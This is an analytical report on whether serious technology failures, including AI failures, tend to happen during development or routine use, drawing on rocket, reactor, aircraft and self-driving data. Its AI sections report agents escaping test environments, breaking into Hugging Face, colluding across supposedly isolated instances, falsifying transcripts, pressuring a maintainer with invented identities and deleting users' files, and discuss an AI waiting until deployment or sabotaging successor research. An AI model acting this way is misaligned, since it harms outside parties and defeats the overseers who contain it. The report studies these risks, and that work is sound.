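| Atlas rocket | Early failure rate with the later trend | 3 |
| Delta rocket | Early failure rate with the later trend | 1 |
| Space Shuttle | Retrospective risk with and without the lessons of two accidents | 5 |
| Commercial reactors | Observed core melts with a 1975 prediction | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical equipment in Duane's data | Early failure rate with the mature rate, then halved | 6 |
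| US Army equipment | Early failure rate with the mature rate, then halved | 3 |

The halving in the last two rows allows for better technology, and Benjamin and colleagues based it on the Shuttle. As further support, they cite a method for predicting human error in which a constant shortage of time makes mistakes five times as likely. They concluded in the 2014 version of the paper that unknown and underappreciated risks are commonly four or five times as large as the known ones.

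Delta did best because its designers started from an existing missile, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches. Soviet engineers developed the Soyuz and Molniya rockets under extreme time pressure. Under the guidelines the paper draws from these differences, a design team with proven technology and little time pressure should add a margin equal to the known risk, while a rushed project with new technology and a rigid hierarchy might need a margin of nine times the known risk. A system needs no margin once it has flown at least 125 times and its risk has clearly levelled off.

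The guidelines are more precise than the evidence behind them. Most rows rest on a single vehicle, so there is no way to tell whether haste, new technology or management was responsible. Delta's ratio of 1 implies a margin of zero, yet the paper cites Delta to justify a margin equal to the known risk, perhaps out of caution. For the older rockets, the ratio measures how much worse early launches were than later ones, which is useful for the question of timing, but it doesn't measure what analysts missed.

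The reactor figure is especially uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years, four times the 0.75 that the 1975 prediction implied. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.8 to about 12, which barely includes 1, the value if the prediction was right. The higher ratio of 10 comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which end soon after the Chernobyl accident, and stopping a count just after an accident makes the rate look higher.

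Their launch data are stronger. They cover 19 rocket systems, including the Shuttle, that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Across each system's first five launches, 21 of 75 failed (28%), compared with 251 of 3,665 over the whole record (7%). Excluding the early launches lowers the long-run rate to 6.4%, so an early launch was more than four times as likely to fail as a later one. The early count omits four systems that had made fewer than five launches by 1999, but they had one failure in six launches between them, so including them would barely change the result.

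### Why the early period outlasts the tests

For the Soyuz and Molniya rockets, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues fitted the decline in total risk with a curve of the form

h(n) = h_0·e^(−0.018n)

Here h_0 is the risk on the first flight and n is the number of flights since. The risk halves about every 40 flights. The similar pace is attributed to a shared policy of removing each fault as soon as its cause became known.

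On this curve, four test flights reduce the risk by only 7%, so a system that enters service after four flights is almost as dangerous as it was on its first. If the risk kept falling at this rate forever, those four flights would account for about 7% of all expected losses, and the first 40 flights would account for half. At the Shuttle's average of about 4.5 flights a year, 40 flights take nine years, and most of that dangerous early period would count as routine use.

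The smooth curve is a rough guide at best. If the Shuttle's risk barely fell over its first 25 flights, as the retrospective estimates suggest, even more of it remained than the curve implies when NASA declared the vehicle operational.

### Cancelled programmes and unfinished counts

Anyone who collects cases in order to find a typical share will run into two kinds of bias.

A test disaster can end a programme, which will then be missing from a list of technologies in use. Suppose 10 people die in testing in each of ten aircraft programmes. The owners cancel four, and 30 more people die in service in each of the other six. Development accounts for 100 of 280 deaths (36%) across all ten programmes, but 60 of 240 (25%) across the six that entered service. The gap would be wider if the owners cancelled the programmes with the most test deaths, as seems likely.

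The same bias affects estimates of risk. If the most dangerous designs never enter service, the test records of those that do will understate the risk of testing a new design that may or may not enter service.

The other bias comes from the date at which a count closes, as the Osprey's falling share illustrates.

| Count closed at the end of | Development deaths | Service deaths | Development share |
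|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 2010 | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 2020 | 30 | 13 | 70% |
| 2023 | 30 | 33 | 48% |

So far, 48% of Osprey deaths have happened in development, but that share will fall to about a third by 2040 if Ospreys are still flying and people die in them at the average rate since 2007. Comparing the 48% with the X-15's 100% therefore means comparing a provisional figure with a final one, since the X-15 stopped flying in 1968.

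The share of deaths that occur in development can stop falling or rise again. For Soyuz, it has stayed at 25% since 1971 because no crew has died on one since. Across a whole field, test deaths in new designs can raise it. In crewed spaceflight, it fell from 100% at the end of 1967 to 26% after the Columbia accident, then rose to 29% when SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight.

### Early danger is common, but there is no typical share

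Across these cases, risk per unit of exposure is usually highest early in a system's life. This is true of new rockets, Soyuz, the Shuttle in retrospect, and the Osprey per flight hour. It is probably true of experimental reactors too, although nobody has a good total of their operating years.

Risk can also rise later. The Shuttle's estimated risk rose after a change to its foam, the Osprey's serious accident rate went up after more than 15 years of service, and criticality accidents at nuclear processing plants began only after a decade. In each case a material, the state of the fleet or the amount of work had changed, so "early" is better understood as soon after the current conditions began.

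A technology's early deaths can also happen in routine use. Both 737 MAX crashes came within two years of the aircraft's entry into service, after its test flights had ended without a death.

The cases don't establish a typical share of deaths in development. The median in the cross-case table is 29%, but adding two more cancelled aircraft that killed someone in testing would raise it to 48%. The early period can also be much riskier than later ones and still account for a small share of the total. In the launch data, the first five flights of each rocket system failed more than four times as often as later flights, but they account for only 8% of the failures because they were only 2% of the launches.

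## AI systems so far: deaths in public use, containment failures mostly in testing

Most known deaths linked to AI happened in public use. Almost all the well-documented containment failures of 2026 happened during training or testing. In these failures, an AI system acted on outside computers that its operators meant to keep it away from, and published accounts report no deaths or injuries. Deaths and containment failures should be counted separately, and both counts depend heavily on how people collect the records.

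### Deaths in cars with driving automation

One clear development death occurred on 18 March 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It gave the employee's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor.

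Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million test miles by then, which gives about 33 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a little over one for all US driving. With only one death, the 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1 to about 190, so it is possible that the test cars were no more dangerous than ordinary ones.

Most of the deaths in public use involve driver assistance, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that covered 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023, including some in which another vehicle hit the Tesla. Twenty-nine people died in these crashes, 14 of them in the 211 crashes where the front of the Tesla hit something in its path.

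Neither number is limited to deaths that Autopilot caused. Drivers were still responsible for their cars, and NHTSA concluded that they were not paying enough attention and that Tesla's system did too little to make them do so. Under the agency's separate reporting rule, a crash counts if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not it contributed.

The difference between being involved in a death and causing it is even clearer with robotaxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At least two people died that year in crashes involving its cars, but Waymo's driving does not appear to have caused either death. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit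 him.

### Deaths that lawsuits attribute to chatbots

In lawsuits filed between October 2024 and December 2025, families attributed at least eight deaths to chatbots, seven of them suicides and one a killing. Two of the suicides involved Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, and the other six deaths involved OpenAI's ChatGPT. These are allegations, and OpenAI has denied causing the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in August 2025. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases, which does not establish that its product caused a death.

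It is hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a suicide because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so we would expect about 72,000 suicides a year in a group that size even if chatbots had no effect. A conversation with a chatbot before a death is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot caused it, although what the chatbot wrote may be strong evidence in a particular case. Lawsuits may also miss deaths because some families never see the conversations.

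| Deaths counted | Development deaths | All deaths | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, and Autopilot crashes where the Tesla hit something ahead | 1 | 15 | 6.7% |
| Uber, and all the Autopilot crashes NHTSA reviewed | 1 | 30 | 3.3% |
| The same 30, plus the two robotaxi crashes | 1 | 32 | 3.1% |
| The same 32, plus eight deaths alleged in lawsuits | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Uber and all the Autopilot crashes, with Autopilot classed as still in testing | 30 | 30 | 100% |

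The last row is there because Tesla sold Autopilot's steering function with the label "beta", a software term for a version still on trial. Taken literally, that label would make every death count as development. Routine use is the better classification, though, because Tesla sold the function to customers for everyday driving, its intended purpose. The Autopilot count ends in August 2023, and adding later deaths would lower development's share further.

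### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious containment failure of 2026 happened during an internal test at OpenAI. The company was testing agents (AI models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software. It had switched off the safeguards that limit such attacks in its public products so it could measure the models' full ability.

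Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. In its first public notice, which it later updated, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

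METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

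The behaviour began before the evaluation. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a message for others, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. Training and evaluation are both part of development, so the case counts as development whichever date one uses.

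METR's account is independent but limited. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reported that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

### Other containment failures in 2026

| Developer | Date | Phase | Outside parties | Reported harm |
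|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May | Security test run by Irregular | Three companies | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI | 18 June | Probably training or evaluation | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unauthorised access, but no personal data |
| OpenAI | July | Internal evaluation | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and accounts on four services | Compromised servers and stolen credentials |
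| Anthropic | Disclosed July to September | Four security evaluations | Three organisations in the July disclosure, and others in a fourth case | Access to personal data, deleted records, compromised accounts and malicious software on real systems |
| Meta | Disclosed 5 August | Security test run by Irregular | One unnamed company | Changes to internal systems |
| OpenAI | 20 September | Training run | None named | None reported |

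Most of the dates and affected parties come from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes the harm in the cases at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One model read a user's personal information, and another downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records. A third compromised unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth uploaded malicious software that real systems installed.

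Several of these cases are connected. Irregular, a security-testing firm, ran the Meta and Google tests. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Meta, Google and Anthropic all traced their incidents to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. Irregular told the Associated Press that the Meta case involved the same issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. OpenAI reports that its models also reached the internet in a misconfigured Irregular test. One contractor's mistake can therefore be counted as several failures at different companies, just as one rocket explosion can account for most of the deaths in a technology's total.

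In OpenAI's case of 20 September, by contrast, a model still in training got past restrictions on its internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, describes the access as limited. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The Medicare case is less certain. It more likely happened during development than in routine use, but OpenAI's public statements do not establish this. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, made the case public on 24 September, and OpenAI said only that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a continuing review of how its agents had used the internet "during training and evaluation". The date of the case also fits development, because OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet without permission in training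 runs since late May.

### Cases reported since October

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it. The model was allowed to use those pages, so its action was harmful but not clearly a containment failure.

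Outside researchers produced another case on 20 October, when Trajectory Labs told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the test, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Because neither Google nor Epoch was running the experiment, a count by developer could easily miss it.

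On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent did not run them, and no email left the system. It is unclear from the Hindustan Times account whether this happened during development or in routine use.

The total number of incidents is much larger than the number with published details. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected their websites or services, according to Tom's Guide. In November California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has yet tested that figure, and it may include incidents that were not containment failures.

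### Classifying a test of a released model

The table contains 11 cases, counting each of the three companies in Google's test separately. Ten of them (91%) clearly happened in training or testing, and the Medicare case may have too.

That count classifies each case by what people were doing at the time. For Chernobyl and the XB-70, the phase depended instead on the system's status. That rule gives a different result here because companies keep testing models after releasing them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, was already available to customers, but the main attacker was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

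Four of the 11 cases clearly involved an unreleased model: the Hugging Face case, the September training run, and the cases involving Anthropic's internal research model and what appears to have been an early version of its Opus 4.6. If all the others count as routine use, development's share of the cases falls to 36%.

Companies release a model together with its safeguards, so a model tested without them is a different system from the one in service. That is one argument for counting the other cases as development, but it would also apply to Chernobyl, where operators had switched off the emergency cooling. Nearly all the cases happened during tests or training, and somewhere between 36% and 100% involved systems still in development.

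OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment, in which staff use a model for real work before or without a public release, is hard to classify as either development or routine use because the company has declared the model ready for its employees but not for anyone else.

### What a rate from safety tests can tell us

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on simulated computer networks. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%, 95% confidence interval about 4% to 15%). Hindustan Times reports 19 actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept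 malicious code.

The 8% figure cannot be applied to public use. The institute asked the agents to break into computers, gave them internet access so they could find their own tools, and disabled the safeguards that block cyberattacks. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet does none of these things. The result also depends heavily on which models were tested, since one model accounted for 89% of the actions.

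Incident rates vary widely even between tests. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, which is fewer than one per 47,000 runs. The UK AISI rate is nearly 4,000 times as high. Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access, so in most of those runs they probably had no opportunity to affect an outside company. A useful exposure figure would count only runs in which the agent had that opportunity.

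### Misbehaviour in public use

Agents do act against their users' wishes in public use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched for such cases in conversations that people had posted on X. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts and scored the evidence in the reports out of 9. Keeping only reports that scored at least 5 and removing duplicates left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding agents got around restrictions on deleting files and destroyed important ones.

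The Loss of Control Observatory, which UK AISI funds, recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Also in July, an investor reported that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent had accidentally deleted most of the files in his home directory (AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*).

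Few of these incidents would count as containment failures, because customers often give an agent access to their files and the internet. An agent that deletes its user's files has done harm without breaking out of anything. Test environments are usually closed, so an agent that reaches the internet from one has broken out. Containment failures are therefore concentrated in testing partly because of how they are defined.

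A broader definition changes the split. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen (41%) come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use. Much of that use was probably internal deployment, because 21 of the 24 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and companies usually publish such reports when they release a model.

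The 41% also depends on which cases METR chose to list. METR found more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its evaluations but listed only the 18 most interesting. If it had listed 100, evaluations would account for 100 of 126 cases, or 79%.

### Why tests may produce more recorded failures

Developers keep detailed records of tests and can search them later, as Anthropic did. They see less of what happens on a customer's computer, and the customer may not notice or report a problem. Better records probably raise testing's share of known failures, although test records are incomplete too. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

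Tests can also provoke the behaviour they record. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents at Trajectory Labs also had an impossible task and instructions to keep trying. Such tests help show what an agent might do under pressure, but they produce more failures per run than ordinary tasks would.

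Disclosure is often voluntary, and outsiders prompted some of it. Google confirmed its May incidents in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. The Medicare case became public 98 days after it happened. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six more incidents on 17 September, the first under a new disclosure framework. A one-month jump in reports may therefore reflect a company's review of old records rather than a rise in failures. Recent months will also look safer than they were until companies finish checking them.

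Even independent investigators depend on companies' cooperation. METR acknowledged that it had considered whether its Hugging Face report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this affected some of the wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Incident databases have a different bias because they rely heavily on news stories, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues note favour events that are new, emotional or deadly. The databases are likely to include a death in a self-driving car, but probably not an agent that ignores an instruction and wastes an afternoon's work. This tends to raise the recorded share of deaths in public use, where victims have families and lawyers, and to leave out minor failures in every phase. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* attributes the growth in documented incidents to both wider deployment and better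 reporting.

Searching social media relies less on journalists, but it is biased towards people who post about AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to check whether growing interest explained their results. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over their study, while posts discussing such behaviour rose 1.7-fold, so incidents rose about 2.9-fold relative to discussion. Growing interest alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, people may also have been using agents more often or for longer jobs, so the rise does not show that agents became more likely to misbehave on a given task.

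Exposure affects the comparison most, because public use involves far more activity than testing. If one test run in 1,000 ended in a serious failure and customers ran agents 10,000 times for every test run, public use would produce as many serious failures as testing even if only one public run in 10 million ended in one. A company would need to review about 30 million public runs without finding a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that the public rate was lower than that.

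## Whether these base rates can say when AI failures will occur

AI's own record is short, and its split between development and routine use depends on who compiled it. When forecasters lack a good record of something, they often use the records of similar things, a method called reference class forecasting. This works well for railways, but people disagree about which older technology is similar to AI, largely because they expect different kinds of failure.

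### What reference class forecasting has improved

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predict badly because they focus on the details of the case at hand and neglect how similar cases turned out. They recommended starting from the outcomes of similar cases, then adjusting for what is special about the new one, but only as far as that information helps predict the result.

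Kahneman illustrated this with a failure of his own. He was on a team writing a school textbook, and its members guessed they would finish in about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had needed at least seven years. The expert already knew this when he made his own guess of about two years. The book took eight more years to finish.

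The economist Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for construction budgets. In 2002 he and his colleagues published the costs of 258 transport projects. Railways had cost 45% more than forecast on average, and roads 20% more. A planner using his method picks the class of project, looks at how its overruns were distributed, and adds enough to the budget to bring the chance of an overrun down to an acceptable level. Under guidance he helped write for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004, planners added 40% to the estimate for a railway if they would accept a 50% chance of an overrun, and 57% if they would accept only a 20% chance.

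There is some evidence that this improves forecasts. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with two standard ones on data from real projects, and it was the most accurate for both cost and duration. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave people in geopolitical forecasting tournaments less than an hour of training, which included advice on finding comparison classes, and their accuracy improved by 6 to 11%. The training also covered other techniques, so base rates may account for only part of the improvement.

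The data in this report are weaker than Flyvbjerg's, which included 58 finished railways with one obvious outcome to measure. This report has only nine cases, and they are not a random sample of dangerous technologies. Some of them overlap, and several are still in service.

### One technology, several classes

In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn used an imaginary patient to show how two base rates can conflict. Suppose nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, but nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics apply to John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, but they support opposite advice about living there.

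AI has the same trouble. Each comparison in the table below has something to recommend it.

| If AI is most like | Reason for the comparison | Development share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Software in wide public use, with a flaw that testing missed | 0% |
| Nuclear power (early deaths) | Rare accidents that can reach many people | 18% |
| Crewed spaceflight (crew) | Few operators, who fly new designs before they fully understand them | 29% |
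| V-22 Osprey | Deadly tests, followed by long service | 48% |
| Uncrewed rockets (lowest tolls) | A stream of new designs that often fail early | 57% |
| X-15 | Experimental systems that the public never uses | 100% |

Using AI as its own reference class does not settle whether failures will occur in development or in routine use, because development accounts for about 3% of the deaths but 91% of the containment failures. A forecaster has to decide whether a future catastrophe would more closely resemble the events that caused those deaths or the containment failures.

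An average of the rows would still depend on which rows someone chose, and it would hide that choice. It is more useful to ask why the shares differ. Exposure, the reach of one accident and the speed of learning explain much of the variation among older technologies. Three groups of writers give very different answers about what each of these would be for AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: most of the risk is in deployment

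Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that ordinary technologies are precedents for AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They treat the invention of AI methods, the building of products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy as separate stages. Most of the effects, good and bad, come with adoption, which is slow where mistakes are dangerous. Their precedent is the electric motor. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to reorganise their buildings and work around it.

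They use the same reasoning to decide where to put safeguards. A model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on defences close to where harm occurs, such as email filters. They also doubt that a dangerously unreliable system would be trusted with important decisions. It would first have to do well at less important ones, and a system that followed instructions in some disastrously literal way would fail at those.

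The 737 MAX fits this account well, because its fault killed no one until the plane was in airline service. The deaths linked to AI so far also fit. But operators have not always waited for proof that a machine is reliable before trusting it. NASA, for example, declared the Shuttle operational after four flights, when the risk was about one in ten.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes the choice of reference class. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the gradual arrival of impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies, and then conclude that AI is normal. The essay accepts that the impacts may be gradual, at least at first, and that some of the policy conclusions may be right. The objection is fair for the timing of failures, because how quickly customers adopt a system is weak evidence of what it can do when its developer finishes training it.

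The July break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for them because it required no adoption. They could reply that it was a lapse in ordinary computer security, which the company eventually found and corrected, and that people keep control of a tool by finding and correcting such lapses. That reply is reasonable for the 2026 incidents, but the other two groups dispute whether it would hold for a much more capable system.

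### METR and Apollo Research: serious risk before release

Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys take place before sale because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that AI policies copied this approach even though a powerful model can endanger outsiders while it is still private. Thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps during training.

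Theft of model weights is the clearest case. A company can end most misuse of a public service by switching it off, but the weights could still be stolen, because they exist from training onward.

Companies will use their most advanced AI systems internally before anyone else has them. For this reason, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, calls internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks. Models already write and check much of the code for their successors. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a capable model could sabotage the research on its successors just by altering a few numbers or hiding an inconvenient result.

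METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before deployment. The nuclear record supports taking such precautions more than it supports any claim about when failures will occur. Development accounted for six of the ten core accidents but only seven of the 38 early deaths.

METR's argument does not depend on a high share of deaths occurring in development, however. Safeguards in development can be essential even if nobody dies in that phase, because people can die long after the last chance to prevent their deaths. Boeing's engineers made the decisive mistakes with the 737 MAX before it entered service, and every death came afterwards. If a thief used stolen model weights to build a weapon, or a model secretly damaged its successor's training, the victims might also die years later, and a count by phase would assign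 their deaths to routine use.

Internal deployment also doesn't fit neatly into either development or routine use. If it counts as routine use, some of the risk before release is risk in routine use, and a finding that no deaths occur in development would not contradict METR or Apollo.

METR concedes that a framework based on testing before release would make sense if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor believe. It also thinks such tests are probably necessary but not sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that no one has died from an internal failure so far, but capabilities have changed so quickly that a few years without deaths is weak evidence about the next model.

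### Yudkowsky and Soares: survivable tests are the wrong tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone used present methods to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, it would probably cause human extinction. Part of their argument is that engineers can improve a rocket because they survive its explosions, whereas nobody would be left to learn from this failure.

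Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that a plan for surviving an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments that do not kill everyone when they fail. Those experiments use weaker systems, and a weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win, so it has no reason to try. The tests therefore differ from the dangerous situation in the respect that matters most, which is whether the AI could win. Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

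His historical cases are mostly about errors that nobody could go back and repair. In 1982 NASA sent new battery software to Viking 1, a lander on Mars. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander received updates through that antenna, so NASA never regained contact. In the 1990s NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and collected in the pipes over 11 months of weightlessness. No ground test had reproduced those 11 months. Both missions had skilled engineers who understood the physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model.

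Several of the technologies in this report failed in conditions outside those covered by testing or normal operation. The Shuttle's test flights did not include a launch in severe cold, Boeing's simulator sessions left out the sensor failure behind both crashes, and Chernobyl's reactor exploded in a state that normal operation would have avoided.

Critics reply that this argument leaves out how much people can learn from failures they survive. In 2022, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered an earlier version of it by saying that researchers would learn a lot from trial and error on weaker systems. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, added that developers might catch a system attempting to take over and study how it went wrong. Models may also begin to deceive people before they are good at it. The Hugging Face agents are a possible example, since they acted against their operators'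 wishes and left a record that investigators could read.

Yudkowsky argues that people will not learn enough from weaker systems, though he does not deny that they can learn something. As one commenter on his essay observed, the disagreement is about how much they will learn. We cannot determine that amount from historical analogies.

These base rates can supply a rough starting point for estimating how often first attempts fail. About half of brand-new rockets failed on their first flight, compared with about one in ten new or modified rockets from experienced developers. Space probes also get only one attempt, and most of them work, so having only one attempt does not by itself make failure certain. Yudkowsky would answer that rocket engineers know why their design ought to work and AI developers do not, so he would expect a failure rate far above 50%. Even a 10% chance of failure would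 be an appalling risk to take with everybody's life.

Base rates also can't include disasters that left nobody to record them, so even a carefully chosen reference class contains only technologies whose failures people survived.

### The two kinds of failure

Suppose a test run is ten times as hazardous as a run in service, and customers make 1,000 runs for every test run. If testing produces D failures on average, service produces 100D, because its hazard is a tenth as high and its exposure 1,000 times as great. The development share is

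D / (D + 100D) = 1/101, or about 1%

This holds whether D is small or large, as long as the system keeps running after each failure and nobody fixes the cause. It describes ordinary accidents that scale with use, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or a car misjudging a junction.

Now suppose the failure can happen only once, either because it is irreversible or because people remove the cause as soon as they see it. What matters then is which phase the first failure falls in. If failures would otherwise arrive independently, the chance that it comes in testing is 1 − e^(−D), and the chance that it ever comes is 1 − e^(−101D). Dividing one by the other gives the development share:

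development share = (1 − e^(−D)) / (1 − e^(−101D))

| Failures expected in testing (D) | Chance that the failure happens in testing | Development share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

Every row uses the same tenfold hazard and thousandfold exposure, but the share ranges from 1% to 99%, depending on how readily testing triggers the failure.

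The 737 MAX was near the top of the table. With 2,000 test flights, D for its false sensor readings would have been about 0.01, so the fault was almost certain to appear first in airline service.

The bottom of the table covers a failure triggered by a new capability. Suppose a model becomes able to break out of its test environment halfway through training, and tends to do so whenever a task rewards it. Thousands of training runs remain, so the first escape happens long before any customer uses the model, and even a thousand times more use after release would barely change that. Most of OpenAI's known containment failures fit this pattern, since they happened during training or evaluation.

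A capability can also appear in development and cause harm later. The calculation assumes that a system behaves the same way in testing and in service. If Yudkowsky is right that a capable system would not act until it expected to succeed, it might wait until customers had given it access to their computers and bank accounts. The failure would then occur in service, for reasons unrelated to the number of runs. If half of such systems waited, the share of capability-triggered failures that occur in development would fall to about 50%.

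To combine the two kinds of failure, let c be the fraction of catastrophic failures that a new capability would trigger, and assume that none of the systems involved waits. If 99% of those failures and 1% of the rest happen during development, the overall development share is nearly equal to c. It is 11% if c is 10%, 50% if c is 50%, and 89% if c is 90%.

The three groups disagree mainly about c. Narayanan and Kapoor expect catastrophe, if it comes, to result from use, so their c is small. METR and Apollo think c is large enough that waiting for release would be reckless. For Yudkowsky and Soares it is close to 100%, although their argument doesn't depend on whether the disaster would begin in a laboratory or after a launch. Aircraft and reactors don't help much in choosing between these values, because their designers worried about parts breaking, and an aircraft that performed well in tests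 did not become able to escape them as a result.

### Where the comparison with machines strains

An aircraft in testing and an aircraft in service usually do different things in different places, but an AI agent training with live tools can reach the same websites as one a customer is using. This makes it harder to separate development from routine use, which calculating a development share requires. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which makes the separation clear again for training. Internal deployment is still hard to classify, because employees may connect a model to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages.

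An AI company that releases new models every few months also repeats the training stage for each one, much as every home-built aeroplane has its own test period. Routine use may therefore lower the share of failures that occur in development less than it does for an airliner type that stays in production for decades.

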